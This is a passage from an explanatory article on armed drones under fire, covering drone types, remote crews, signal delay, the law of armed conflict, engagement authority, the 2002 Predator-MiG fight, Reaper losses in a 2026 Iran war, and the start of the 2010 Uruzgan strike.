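# Armed drones under fire: who decides to shoot back, by what right, and who answers for it

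## What is an armed drone, and who is flying it?

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons and has no one on board. Some weigh several tonnes, and a crew flies them by satellite from another continent. Others weigh a few kilograms, and one soldier steers them from a cellar near the front. Still others fly to preset coordinates with nobody steering. The United States first sent armed drones to war in 2001, and by 2026 they were everyday weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East.

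When someone shoots at a large drone, its crew is usually far out of reach. Shooting back then doesn't save the crew's own lives, though it may save other people's, and much of the legal and moral argument about armed drones under fire depends on that difference.

### From the Predator to the Shahed

Large remotely piloted aircraft came first. The American MQ-1 Predator entered service in 1995 as a reconnaissance aircraft, and in its early years it filmed the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It weighed about a tonne at take-off and could fly some 740 km to a target area, then circle there for 14 hours. In June 2000 the US Air Force told the programme office to look into arming it. Engineers strengthened the wings, hung missile mounts under them and added a laser to guide the missile. On 16 February 2001 a Predator fired its first Hellfire, an anti-tank missile, over a range in Nevada. No armed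 Predator had been used in war before the September 11 attacks, but the United States was using them over Afghanistan by the end of the year.

The Predator's successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, is more than four times as heavy. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a wingspan of 20 metres, a take-off weight of up to 4,760 kg and a load of up to eight Hellfires; the aircraft can also carry guided bombs. The Air Force puts its range at about 1,850 km, while the British Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) gave roughly 5,900 km, presumably because the two figures measure different things. The Reaper's endurance of around 18 hours is a better guide to its purpose. It cruises at 160 knots (about 300 km/h), normally no higher than 25,000 feet.

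The Reaper flies slowly in circles for most of a day, which makes it good at watching and fairly easy to shoot down. It dates from the counterterrorism campaigns after 2001, when nobody was contesting the skies it flew in, as Air Force Times noted in *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). Iran contested them in the war that began in February 2026, and US forces lost at least 45 Reapers, according to officials whose count appears in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The list doesn't give the cause of each loss, so some may not have been shot down. It also includes three aircraft that officials called MQ-1s. The Air Force retired its MQ-1, the Predator, in 2018, so these were probably Gray Eagles, an Army aircraft descended from it. By mid-May the Air Force had about 135 Reapers left, less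 than half its 2022 fleet, and Stassis reported in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (2026) that the manufacturer would need two to three years to restart production. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had already replaced its Reapers with a newer relative, Protector, in October 2025, according to the RAF's *Reaper MQ-9A*.

First-person-view (FPV) drones are at the other end of the scale. The pilot wears a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. Most pilots fly the drone straight into the target, though some drones drop a munition instead. Russian and Ukrainian forces both began using them in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and both armies depended on them by 2023. The US Army also has a programme to give its platoons FPV drones, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported. FPV drones usually hit targets 25 to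 30 km away, though in 2026 a Ukrainian border guard unit struck a truck at 103 km, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor called a record. Pilots flying at those distances are normally still within reach of the other side's drones and artillery, so they are remote only in a weak sense.

A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. An FPV drone used for ramming fits that description, but people mostly use the term for larger drones with a longer range. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136. Reed (2026), in *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, puts it at roughly 200 kg, with a warhead of 40 to 90 kg and a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km. It navigates by inertial sensors and satellite positioning, so in its basic form it needs no pilot after launch. Each costs $20,000 to $50,000, whereas a set of four Reapers with a ground station and satellite link cost $56.5 million in 2011 dollars.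 The Ministry of Defence would class a Shahed with cruise missiles rather than unmanned aircraft, because it exists mainly to deliver a warhead and nobody expects to get it back.

Only some of these aircraft can return fire in the ordinary sense. A Shahed has no weapon besides its warhead, and usually no operator is watching through it. An FPV pilot who sees a soldier taking aim can steer the drone into that soldier, but that ends the flight. A Reaper crew can watch, wait, ask for permission, shoot and keep watching, so most of the hard questions about authority and judgement concern large remotely piloted aircraft.

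### The parts of a large system

A Reaper is useful only as part of a larger system. A complete British system had four aircraft, two ground control stations, communications equipment, spares and the people to run it. The crew sits in a ground control station. In *RAF Waddington marks 10 years Reaper operations*, a Reaper pilot at the Lincolnshire base told Forces News that the station was essentially a large shipping container with a cockpit inside, that it had the same controls as any other aircraft, and that the aircraft itself was 3,000 miles away.

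Two crews share each flight. A local crew at an airfield in or near the war zone handles take-off over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between antenna and aircraft. Once the Reaper is up, a distant crew takes over and flies the mission over a satellite link, then hands the aircraft back to the local crew for landing. The US Air Force calls this remote split operations. It keeps most of the people at home and avoids the satellite delay during take-off and landing.

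Commands from a distant crew can take a long route to the aircraft. In the Ministry of Defence's illustration, a crew in Britain sends commands by fibre-optic cable to a ground station in Germany, which relays them by satellite to a Reaper over the Middle East. The aircraft took off from a Mediterranean base, and its video returns to the crew by the same route. Few countries can afford such a network. The ministry reckoned that a remotely piloted aircraft needs at least as many people as a crewed one, though fewer of them are near the fighting.

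The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator sits next to the pilot, works the cameras, and guides the weapons. For a laser-guided missile, this means holding the beam on the target until impact. British Reapers had a third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator. The RAF drew coordinators from its intelligence trades and eventually awarded them a flying badge. *Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, a recruiting notice from the contractor EE Innovations, gives some idea of the work: using air and ground mapping to plan surveillance that meets a commander's needs, and knowing the weapons well enough to advise the crew on using them lawfully. American crews add a coordinator when the mission needs one.

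A drone crew has much more company than a fighter pilot alone in a cockpit. An imagery analyst studies the same video and tells commanders what is on the ground, a job Forces News described in *The Reaper drone and the analyst behind the RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon*. Headquarters staff often watch the live feed, and the crew can consult a legal adviser during the flight.

### Two bodies of law

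The law of armed conflict governs how the parties to a war fight it. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. No special rules exist for drones, as Weizmann explains in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, so the general rules apply. Three of them come up repeatedly.

Distinction means that a force may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian objects. Fighters here are members of a state's armed forces and those members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to Weizmann, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects; the harm must follow directly from the act; and the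 act's purpose must be to help one party to the conflict at another's expense. A villager who fires a machine gun at a low-flying drone to help an insurgent group would seem to meet all three. One who fires because the drone has circled the house for a week looks the same on a screen but may well fail the third.

In this body of law, proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. An attack is illegal if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count in this comparison.

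Attackers must take precautions before an attack. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose the weapon, timing and angle of approach with the aim of sparing civilians. If they are in doubt, they must find out more. Weizmann accepts that less checking is feasible when a target appears suddenly, because there is less time. A crew whose aircraft has just come under fire might make this argument, though it is weaker when nobody is on board.

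All of this applies only in an armed conflict. Elsewhere, the far stricter rules of human rights law allow lethal force only as a last resort, essentially to protect people against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

The law on resorting to force concerns an earlier question, whether a state may use force against another state at all. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence or under Security Council measures. Self-defence must also be proportionate, but in a different sense, which compares the state's whole response with what is needed to stop the attack that prompted it.

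A response can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a country shoots down a drone, and the drone's owner replies by bombing forty air bases without hurting a single civilian. Every strike might be proportionate under the law of armed conflict, but the campaign would still be wildly disproportionate as self-defence. If the owner instead fires one missile at the battery responsible, knowing that it stands beside a full school, the response is modest as self-defence (leaving aside whether the loss of a drone justifies any force at all) but almost certainly illegal under the law of armed conflict.

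### How much the machine does by itself

A Reaper is remotely controlled. Software may hold its height or follow a route, but people choose the target and fire the weapon.

Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun that entered service in the 1980s, is an example of supervised autonomy. Its land version, C-RAM, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. In automatic mode, these guns detect targets and fire without an order, because no person could react in time. People set the limits beforehand, and an operator can switch the gun off.

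With full autonomy, nobody needs to approve or watch the individual attack. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a one-way attack drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on their source without any further command. Whether the Harpy counts as fully autonomous depends on the definition. The Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's broader intent and choose between courses of action, and in 2017 it said that no fully autonomous weapon existed. A more common definition requires only that a weapon, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, which the Harpy has been able to do since the 1990s.

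Many newer drones fall in between. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Ukrainian forces using one-way attack drones with a range of 30 to 200 km, such as the American-developed Hornet. Their software helps them home in on a target even through jamming.

### Fire at the drone and fire at people

Two situations can lead a remote crew to shoot back, and they raise different questions.

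When somebody fires at a drone, who is in danger depends on the type of drone. If a missile battery or a machine gunner attacks a Reaper, its crew is safe in a container in Nevada. The crew stands to lose an expensive aircraft, the pictures it was sending, and perhaps sensitive equipment that the enemy can recover from the wreck. With an FPV drone, the person shooting at it is more often the one whose life is at risk. A Ukrainian soldier named Meskov, himself a drone pilot, ran into a building to escape one, and it followed him. He recalled in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that he had no time even to pick up his rifle. The explosion shattered his knee.

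In the other situation, somebody fires at people the drone is there to protect. The US Air Force lists close air support and watching over convoys and raids among the Reaper's tasks. If gunmen ambush a patrol below, the drone itself may be in no danger. The crew shoots to save the soldiers on the ground, much as the pilot of a crewed aircraft would, and people may die whether or not the crew fires.

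Defending a drone and defending people can overlap. Troops may be relying on the drone overhead, and shooting it down may be the first step in attacking them. A gun firing at a drone may also be about to fire on a helicopter carrying people. A crew that destroys the gun for that reason is protecting the passengers, but it has to know that the helicopter is coming.

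## What can a remote crew do when its aircraft is fired on?

A remote crew can usually do very little when its aircraft is fired on. A guided missile can reach a Reaper within seconds, and the aircraft is too slow to evade it. Against a machine gun, or a fighter pilot who keeps missing, the crew may have minutes to respond and several things to try. Drones have rarely shot back during an attack. The best-known case was in December 2002, when a Predator fired at an Iraqi fighter over southern Iraq, missed, and was shot down.

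### How the crew finds out

A remote crew has only a camera picture, instrument readings and whatever other people tell it, whereas a pilot in a cockpit can look over a shoulder, hear a bang or feel the aircraft shake.

The camera is of limited use for spotting an attacker, because the sensor operator normally points it at something on the ground and zooms in. TWZ (2023), a defence news site, likened the view to looking through a soda straw. A crew zoomed in far enough to pick out one person in a courtyard cannot see a missile launcher two kilometres down the road. Nor can it see a fighter approaching from behind. StrategyPage's *Iraq* (2002) gave this as one reason the Predator was an easy target for any Iraqi aircraft with a cannon.

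A radar warning receiver detects the radar beams that air defences use to track an aircraft, so it can alert the crew before anyone fires. A photograph in TWZ's *USAF Officially Retires MQ-1 Predator* (2018) shows that the manufacturer, General Atomics, had fitted one to a Reaper by then, along with an electronic warfare pod. But the receiver gives no warning of a gunner who aims by eye or a soldier with a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile, because neither uses radar.

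Other aircraft may see what the drone's camera misses. The same TWZ article suggested that they could send the positions of nearby threats to a Reaper over Link 16, a military data network, and that the satellite link could relay them to the crew. This only helps if someone else is watching the same airspace.

Sometimes a crew's first sign of an attack is the loss of its video feed, but a broken link can also cause that. A US official told reporters that an unspecified number of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their crews lost contact with them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). An enemy can also break the link on purpose. Iran's Revolutionary Guards say they captured six small American MQM-170 drones by electronic means, though nobody has independently confirmed this (Linnemann, *MQ-9*, 2026). Without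 a picture, a crew can't shoot back and may not know whether anyone attacked. TWZ wrote that Russian fighters often followed Reapers over Syria, and that if a Reaper went down there, the Americans might never be able to confirm how.

### Ten seconds

Everything a distant crew sees is slightly out of date. The satellites that carry these links typically sit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a signal must travel at least 72,000 km up and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The crew's command takes another quarter of a second to reach the aircraft. Compressing and encrypting the video adds more delay, as does any relay on the ground, such as the British link's routing through Germany. Only the local crew, which uses a direct radio link, avoids most of this delay.

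To see how much the delay matters, suppose that a launcher 8 km from a Reaper fires a missile that averages 800 metres per second. The link takes one second in each direction, including all processing. The crew happens to have its camera on the launcher already and needs three seconds to recognise the launch and act. The Reaper flies at its cruising speed, about 82 metres per second, and its Hellfire missile averages 320 metres per second. Apart from the cruising speed, these figures are round assumptions and do not describe any particular missile or link.

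| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The enemy missile leaves the launcher |
| 1 second | The flash appears on the crew's screen |
| 4 seconds | The crew sends a command |
| 5 seconds | The Reaper receives it and turns, releases decoys or fires a Hellfire |
| 10 seconds | The enemy missile arrives; the Reaper has moved about 400 metres since the command |
| 30 seconds | The Hellfire would reach the launcher |

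The Hellfire is 20 seconds too late to save the aircraft. It would probably miss as well, because the laser that guides it went down with the Reaper. (Another aircraft, or a soldier with a laser on the ground, could in principle take over.)

Even if the satellite link had no delay and the crew reacted instantly, the Hellfire would need 25 seconds to reach the launcher, against 10 for the enemy missile to reach the Reaper. A pilot on board would also be too late. The delay matters much more for decoys and jamming, which have to start before the missile arrives. In the example, the link takes two of the ten seconds. If the launcher were only 4 km away, it would take two of five, leaving too little time for the crew's command to take effect.

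The example also makes the crew's job easier by assuming that the camera is already pointing at the launcher, so the sensor operator doesn't have to find it, and that nobody asks for permission to fire.

A machine gunner may fire repeatedly at an aircraft several kilometres away and never hit it, and a missile can miss too. The crew then has time to find the source and could fire a Hellfire missile at it. So a crew can realistically return fire against a ground attacker mainly when the first attack has failed, and by then it could also fly the aircraft away.

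### Dodging, jamming, leaving and calling for help

Dodging is close to useless against a missile. A Reaper has long, thin wings and a propeller, and TWZ advised against dogfighting in one because of the time lag and the crew's narrow view.

Decoys and jamming stand a better chance, and they harm nobody. General Atomics sells a self-protection pod for the Reaper. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, listed the options in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*: flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles, strips of aluminium called chaff to confuse radar, and transmitters to jam or deceive it. Such a pod can also monitor every direction, which makes up for some of what the camera misses. Cantwell said in April 2026 that until then nobody had thought these devices worth the money.

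The crew can fly the aircraft away if the warning comes early enough. Crews flying Predators over Iraq reportedly did this in 2002 when Iraqi fighters tried to intercept them. Leaving saves the aircraft but ends the surveillance, which may suit the attacker as well as shooting the aircraft down.

The crew can also call for help by giving the gun's position to a fighter or an artillery unit. Other people then decide whether to attack the gun. Help may arrive after the drone has gone down, so the call often helps the next aircraft more than the one under fire.

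Finally, because the crew is not on board, it can accept losing the aircraft and keep filming. A picture of the launcher may be more useful than a late evasive turn.

### The Predator that fired back

After the 1991 Gulf War, American and British aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. Iraqi forces fired at those patrols almost 500 times in 2002, mostly with missiles from the ground, according to PBS NewsHour's *Unmanned U.S. Plane Shot Down Over Iraq* (2002). Iraqi aircraft also entered the zones 14 times that year, by StrategyPage's count, and left when American or British fighters took off and flew towards them.

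Predators were in particular danger. Iraqi ground fire had brought down two in 2001, on 27 August and 10 October, and probably a third on 11 September, according to *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002), a report from the Pentagon's news service.

The Air Force responded by putting Stingers on some of its Predators. The Stinger is a heat-seeking missile light enough for a soldier to fire from the shoulder. It steers itself after launch, so it can still reach its target if the drone is shot down. Certifying it for the Predator took 91 days, according to *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (Boyne, 2009). The Air Force Flight Test Center's note *September 23, 2002* records that the head of the Air Force gave the centre one week to organise a test of a Stinger "against" a Predator. This test may have been part of the same programme, but "against" could also mean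 that the testers were shooting at the drone.

On 23 December 2002 a Predator armed with Stinger missiles was on reconnaissance over the southern no-fly zone when a MiG-25, one of the fastest fighters ever built, turned towards it. About two weeks later, CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* described the footage from the Predator's camera. The MiG appears as a white blip in the middle of the screen. It fires, and the missile's trail moves from left to right. The Predator fires back, and the two trails pass each other. A second white dot then grows until it is recognisable as the Iraqi missile, just before it hits the Predator.

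Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that day that officials were assuming the Iraqis had shot the aircraft down but did not know for sure. General Richard Myers, the top U.S. military officer, called it a lucky shot, while an Iraqi spokesman called it a planned operation. The shootdown was the first known case of an Iraqi aircraft shooting down an American or British aircraft in either no-fly zone.

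Accounts differ on why the Stinger missed. CBS News reported that it fell short, and that the Predator's missiles had less range than the Iraqi ones. According to Guinness World Records' *First aerial battle involving an unmanned aerial vehicle*, the Iraqi missile diverted the Stinger. TWZ's account combines the two explanations. In it, the MiG fired from too far away for the Stinger to lock on to it, and the Stinger followed the hot exhaust of the incoming missile. That would explain both of the other versions, but TWZ's writer heard it second-hand, years later. On a grainy video, a missile following the wrong heat source could look much like one running out of range. In all of these versions, the Iraqi pilot could shoot from further away, so the Predator's crew was already at a disadvantage when it fired.

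Some accounts describe the flight as a trap. TWZ repeats hearsay that Predators first lured Iraqi fighters across the boundary and fled, until one day a Predator turned to face the MiG. Christian (2010), a blogger at Military.com, reprinted a similar story from an anonymous reader who claimed to have attended an official briefing. In the reader's version, the same Iraqi pilot had already shot down one drone, and the Americans sent the second to lure the pilot back. That contradicts the Pentagon's statement that no Iraqi aircraft had shot down a drone before. The flight may have been a trap, but neither source is strong enough to establish it.

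Boyne and TWZ both argue that the shot worked as a deterrent even though it missed, because Iraqi fighters never attacked a Predator again. That is weak evidence, because the United States invaded less than three months later, in March 2003, and the Iraqi air force was short of spare parts. Iraqi jets also entered the southern zone again about two weeks after the fight, and Pentagon officials told CBS News that the Iraqis were hoping to shoot down another Predator.

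Four days after the fight, a Predator destroyed an Iraqi air defence target, a van that was controlling a mobile missile system, according to CNN's *Predator Drone Destroyed Iraqi Communications Van* (2002). CNN's correspondent said that the Predator had "fired back", but also called the attack part of an offensive strike, and nothing in the report suggests that the van's crew had shot at that aircraft. Another Predator destroyed a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun near Al Amarah on 22 March 2003. The U.S. Air Force's *First Predator strike takes out anti-air threat* (2003) described the gun as a threat to aircraft in general and didn't claim that it had fired first. Both strikes made flying safer for later aircraft, and at least the first looks like a planned attack. Drones have been much more useful for destroying air defences in this way than for winning one-on-one fights.

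### Better weapons since then

Predators soon stopped carrying Stingers. For years afterward they mostly flew where nobody had fighters to send against them, and carrying an air-to-air missile meant carrying one fewer for ground targets.

The Air Force returned to the idea with the Reaper, which shot down a target drone in a 2017 test using an AIM-9X, a heat-seeking missile that fighters carry. In 2020 another Reaper shot down a target imitating a cruise missile. The AIM-9X would remove some of the handicaps of 2002. It has a longer range than the Stinger and can turn towards a target well off to the side, and the newer version can lock on after launch, using position data from elsewhere. A crew could therefore shoot at a fighter without pointing the Reaper's nose at it, as long as the crew knew where the fighter was.

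TWZ saw no sign in 2023 that Reapers carried these missiles on real missions. It was writing on the day a Russian fighter collided with a Reaper over the Black Sea, when many people were asking why the drone couldn't defend itself. It also doubted that the rules would let a Reaper crew shoot first outside open war. Having to wait for the other side to fire is a serious handicap, because the crew may not see the shot coming.

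In May 2026 the manufacturer announced another weapon. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate APKWS on MQ-9A Reaper* (2026) describes Air Force crews in Nevada firing laser-guided rockets, some of them at targets in the air. Defense One (2026) quoted the company's president on using the rockets against one-way attack drones, which don't threaten the Reaper itself. Iran's cheap Shahed drones had killed American troops and damaged bases, and the United States had been sending fighters with million-dollar missiles to shoot them down. A Reaper with these rockets would protect people and bases on the ground.

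### The drones that did not shoot

On 1 November 2012, two Iranian Su-25 ground-attack jets found a Predator drone about 16 miles off Iran's coast and fired their cannons at it. They made several passes and missed every time, according to Sandboxx, a military news site. The Predator had no weapon for use against aircraft. It is still unclear whether the pilots were trying to hit the drone or to frighten its owners.

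The United States responded by sending fighters to escort its drones. In March 2013 an Iranian F-4 closed in on another Predator, unaware that an American F-22 was flying beneath it. The F-22's pilot inspected the F-4's weapons from below, then pulled up alongside and radioed, "You really oughta go home." The Iranians left. An escort pilot can see in every direction, reacts without a satellite delay and is much harder to ignore. But escorting puts a person in danger to protect an aircraft with no one aboard, and ties up an expensive fighter for hours. The escorts had presumably stopped, at least for some flights, by 2019, when Iran shot down an unarmed Global Hawk reconnaissance drone.

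Over Yemen, the Houthis, a rebel movement that controls much of the north, attacked from the ground. They had shot down at least five American military drones by May 2024, according to *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen* (Gambrell, 2024). In March and April 2025 alone, they brought down at least seven Reapers. The Washington Times (2026) put their total at 17 drones in nine years.

Even the ownership of a downed drone can be uncertain. When photographs of a nearly intact Reaper in the Yemeni desert appeared in May 2024, a defence official said the Air Force had not lost any aircraft in the region. Gambrell pointed out that other American forces had flown Reapers there. One of the wreck's hatches appeared to be open, which suggests that someone on the ground had reached the equipment inside.

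The US has lost far more aircraft in the Iran war than in any of the cases above. Martinez (2026), in *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed*, reported the first dozen or so losses by 17 March, less than three weeks into the war. Iran destroyed some of those on the ground, where they had no chance to evade. By 8 July Iran had shot down roughly 30, a US official said in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). On 13 August, three officials gave a total of at least 45 lost. The July figure covers aircraft that Iran shot down, while the August one includes crashes after link failures, so the difference between them can't be read as 15 shootdowns in five weeks.

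The Congressional Research Service was still using the August count in October. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026) reported that Iran had also downed at least two of the aircraft that officials call MQ-1s in mid-September. Iran's own count of Reapers reached 56 on 6 November, when it claimed one over the island of Qeshm. On 21 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed another claim from an Iranian state broadcaster in *IRGC Shoots Down US MQ-9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which would bring the total to at least 57. The Iranian figure isn't absurd next to an American one that is three months older, but it comes from a party to the war.

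It is hard to tell how the losses have affected tactics. The Pentagon and US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, declined to discuss them with reporters. If even some of Iran's November claims are true, Reapers were still flying around the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had been shooting them down for months. The Air Force's top officer, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told lawmakers in May that the Reaper had become a "most valuable player" and that no other aircraft came close in the number of strikes. The US military appears to have decided to keep flying Reapers and accept the losses, though crews may well have changed their routes or altitudes without announcing it.

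### What an empty aircraft is worth

ABC News puts the price of a Reaper in the last batch at $16 million, while the Air Force told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. At those prices, forty-five Reapers cost between $720 million and well over $1.3 billion.

That is a lot of money, but losing a crewed aircraft can cost far more. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, President Trump said the rescue of its two crew members involved 68 fighters, 48 tanker aircraft, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. Two special operations aircraft worth more than $100 million each did not return. Cantwell said it would be far better to have "robot planes" shot down than to mount such an operation for one pilot, and favoured sending Reapers "every day, twice on Sunday".

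Because nobody is aboard a Reaper, its crew has less reason to shoot back when it is fired on than a pilot in a cockpit does, and its commanders have less reason to pay for protection. If the aircraft costs $16 million, losing one occasionally may be cheaper than fitting all of them with defensive pods or sending fighters on every flight.

This reasoning depends on being able to replace the aircraft. The Predator of 2002 cost only $3.7 million, but the Air Force had about 20 of them and wanted them to hunt for Iraqi missile launchers in the coming war. That shortage, more than the price, may explain the hurry to arm them. Reapers are now scarce too. Before the Iran war the Air Force had about 165, already fewer than the 189 that Defence Industry Europe says it needs, and the manufacturer has closed the production line. Each loss now takes away flying hours that the Air Force can't quickly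 replace, so the pods that nobody wanted may start to seem worth buying. In the longer term, though, the Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with less expensive armed drones that can attack in swarms. For those, the sensible response to enemy fire would usually be to send another drone.

One-way attack drones are the extreme case, since their owners never expect them back. Even so, in December 2025 Ukrainian drone specialists reported a Russian Shahed-type drone carrying an R-60, a Soviet-designed short-range air-to-air missile. Someone would need a camera and a radio link to aim it, which the basic Shahed lacks. The missile makes more sense as a threat to the helicopters and light aircraft that Ukraine sends up to hunt Shaheds, which have people on board, than as protection for the drone.

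## Who decides to fire?

In most attacks by a large drone, a commander away from the remote crew decides whether to fire. This commander holds engagement authority, the power to approve a particular attack. A controller passes the approval to the crew, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. When troops on the ground are in danger, their own commander can usually approve an attack alone, with fewer checks. In February 2010 an American captain in Afghanistan used that power to approve an attack on three vehicles full of civilians, after a Predator crew had watched them for more than three hours.

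### From sighting to impact

Suppose a Reaper crew in Nevada sees men setting up a mortar near a friendly base. *Cleared hot*, an article by Thompson, a US Air Force public affairs writer, describes the procedure for targets that appear during a mission, as this one does.

The crew must first work out what it is looking at. Drake, an Air National Guard captain, described this stage in *Current U.S. Air Force Drone Operations and their Conduct* (2011), based on interviews with two drone pilots. The pilot moves the aircraft to get a better view, and the sensor operator changes the camera or its angle. The mission intelligence coordinator checks the target's identity and estimates who else the weapon might hurt. All three look for civilians and protected buildings such as hospitals. Image analysts may also type what they see into a chat room. Troops on the ground often can't read that chat,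 so they depend on the pilot to relay it by radio.

The pilot reports the target to a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who directs aircraft for the ground troops. The JTAC passes the report to the ground force commander, the officer in charge of those troops. A targeting specialist estimates the likely harm to civilians for the commander, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful but cannot approve or forbid it. In Thompson's account, a commander who is satisfied must still get approval from the nearest general up the chain of command.

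The JTAC then reads the pilot a standard briefing, called a nine-line, and clears the crew to attack. The pilot explains the plan to the sensor operator, goes through the checklists and fires. From then on, the sensor operator has to hold the laser on the target.

The JTAC can call off the attack at any point before launch. After launch, if there is enough time, the JTAC can order the sensor operator to move the laser to a spot where the missile will hurt nobody. Suppose the satellite link takes one second in each direction and a child runs into view three seconds before impact. The child appears on the screen with two seconds left. Even if the sensor operator reacts instantly, the laser moves with one second left, when a missile travelling at 320 metres per second is 320 metres from the target. That may be too late to steer the missile far enough away.

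According to Thompson, getting approval can take from a few minutes to several hours. The crew may change in that time. AIN's *Remote Control* (2014) reported that RAF Reaper crews worked shifts of eight and a half hours but spent only two periods of two hours at the controls. The pilot who fires may therefore have taken over from the one who found the target, and may know the target's history mostly from a handover.

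### Three routes to a strike

For a planned strike, staff nominate and vet a target before the aircraft arrives. Specialists choose the weapon and estimate civilian harm, and the headquarters that runs the air campaign checks that the attack meets the rules of engagement. The crew receives a target that others have approved, but it still has to confirm that the right person or object is there and that no civilians have entered the area. Thompson quotes an officer who said that most strikes by the Air Force's main drone wing were instead against targets that appeared during a mission.

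| | Planned strike | Target that appears during a mission | Support to troops under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the target | Staff, before the flight | The crew or the troops | Usually the troops in danger |
| Who approves it | A commander, through the air headquarters | The ground force commander, sometimes with a general's approval | Usually the ground force commander alone |
| Checks for civilians | Vetting and a formal estimate, then a last look | A formal estimate, and hours of watching if time allows | Whatever the crew, analysts and troops can establish in time |
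| Legal advice | Before the flight | During the mission | Only if there is time and somebody asks |

The level of approval required depends on the campaign and the target. Drake wrote that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and for some time afterwards, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to personally approve any strike that might cause more than 30 civilian casualties. In Afghanistan several years later, a commander apparently might need higher approval for a strike that put any civilians at risk. The crew could share its video with whoever had to approve the strike, even someone in the White House.

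British Reapers operated under the same rules of engagement and chain of command as the RAF's crewed aircraft, according to the Ministry of Defence. Crews could get political as well as legal advice during a flight. The ministry also warned in its doctrine that legal responsibility might lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to authorise an attack.

### When troops are under fire

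Troops in a firefight can't wait long for a decision to strike. One Reaper pilot told Thompson of killing enemy fighters who were 15 metres from the friendly troops they were attacking. At that distance, the troops could be killed during a ten-minute discussion of the target. The troops' commander also knows things that a general at a distant headquarters doesn't, such as where each soldier is and whether they can retreat.

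The rules of engagement therefore let the commander defend the unit and friendly forces nearby without asking permission, an authority called unit self-defence. Under US rules, it covers hostile intent as well as an attack already under way. The commander is still formally required to identify the target and spare civilians, but acts without the long observation, the general's approval and, often, the lawyer. The decision rests largely on the judgement of one officer, who may be under fire at the time.

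The JTAC is under the same pressure. In NPR's *Airmen On Ground Aid Effort To Avert Afghan Deaths* (2011), a controller named Oliver described being pinned down with only an aircraft to call on: "everybody's depending on you to make sure you hit the right target."

This shorter route exists to protect people, so it is harder to justify when only the drone is under fire.

A drone crew may not be able to shoot even when troops are under fire. Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper* describes how a British crew watched snipers fire at friendly troops through a hole in a wall and then go back into a building. British rules required the crew to see hostile activity before it could get clearance. The identification lapsed each time the snipers went inside, and they kept doing so before the crew could complete the process. The rule protected anyone else who might walk out of the building, but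 it left the troops exposed to the next shot.

An F-16 may have fuel for only 60 to 90 minutes over the target, so its pilot has little time to consult anyone. One of Drake's interviewees, who had flown both F-16s and drones, said that with so many people in the room a drone pilot got "better answers at every turn". That is plausible when the crew has hours to spare, but in a firefight more people also means more messages to miss or misunderstand. In April 2011 an American drone supporting a Marine platoon under fire in Helmand province killed two Americans, the Press Herald reported. The people involved in the decision were at the Marines' base in Afghanistan, the crew's station in Nevada, an analyst's desk in Indiana and a coordinator's post in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

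### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The best-documented failure of this system is an attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The record of Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US Army runs to about 2,000 pages and includes transcripts of what the Predator crew said during the flight. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, called the attack the only drone operation documented publicly in such detail.

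At about 3 a.m., helicopters dropped off a dozen American special forces soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and they heard insurgents on the radio calling for an attack on them.

Around 5 a.m. the crew of an AC-130, a large gunship, noticed vehicles meeting a few miles to the north. Two drivers flashed their headlights. At 5:14 the ground force commander, an Army captain, told the aircrew he intended "to destroy the vehicles and the personnel", according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, an edited reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. He first needed positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that they were a legitimate target. The AC-130 crew couldn't provide it and soon left, short of fuel.

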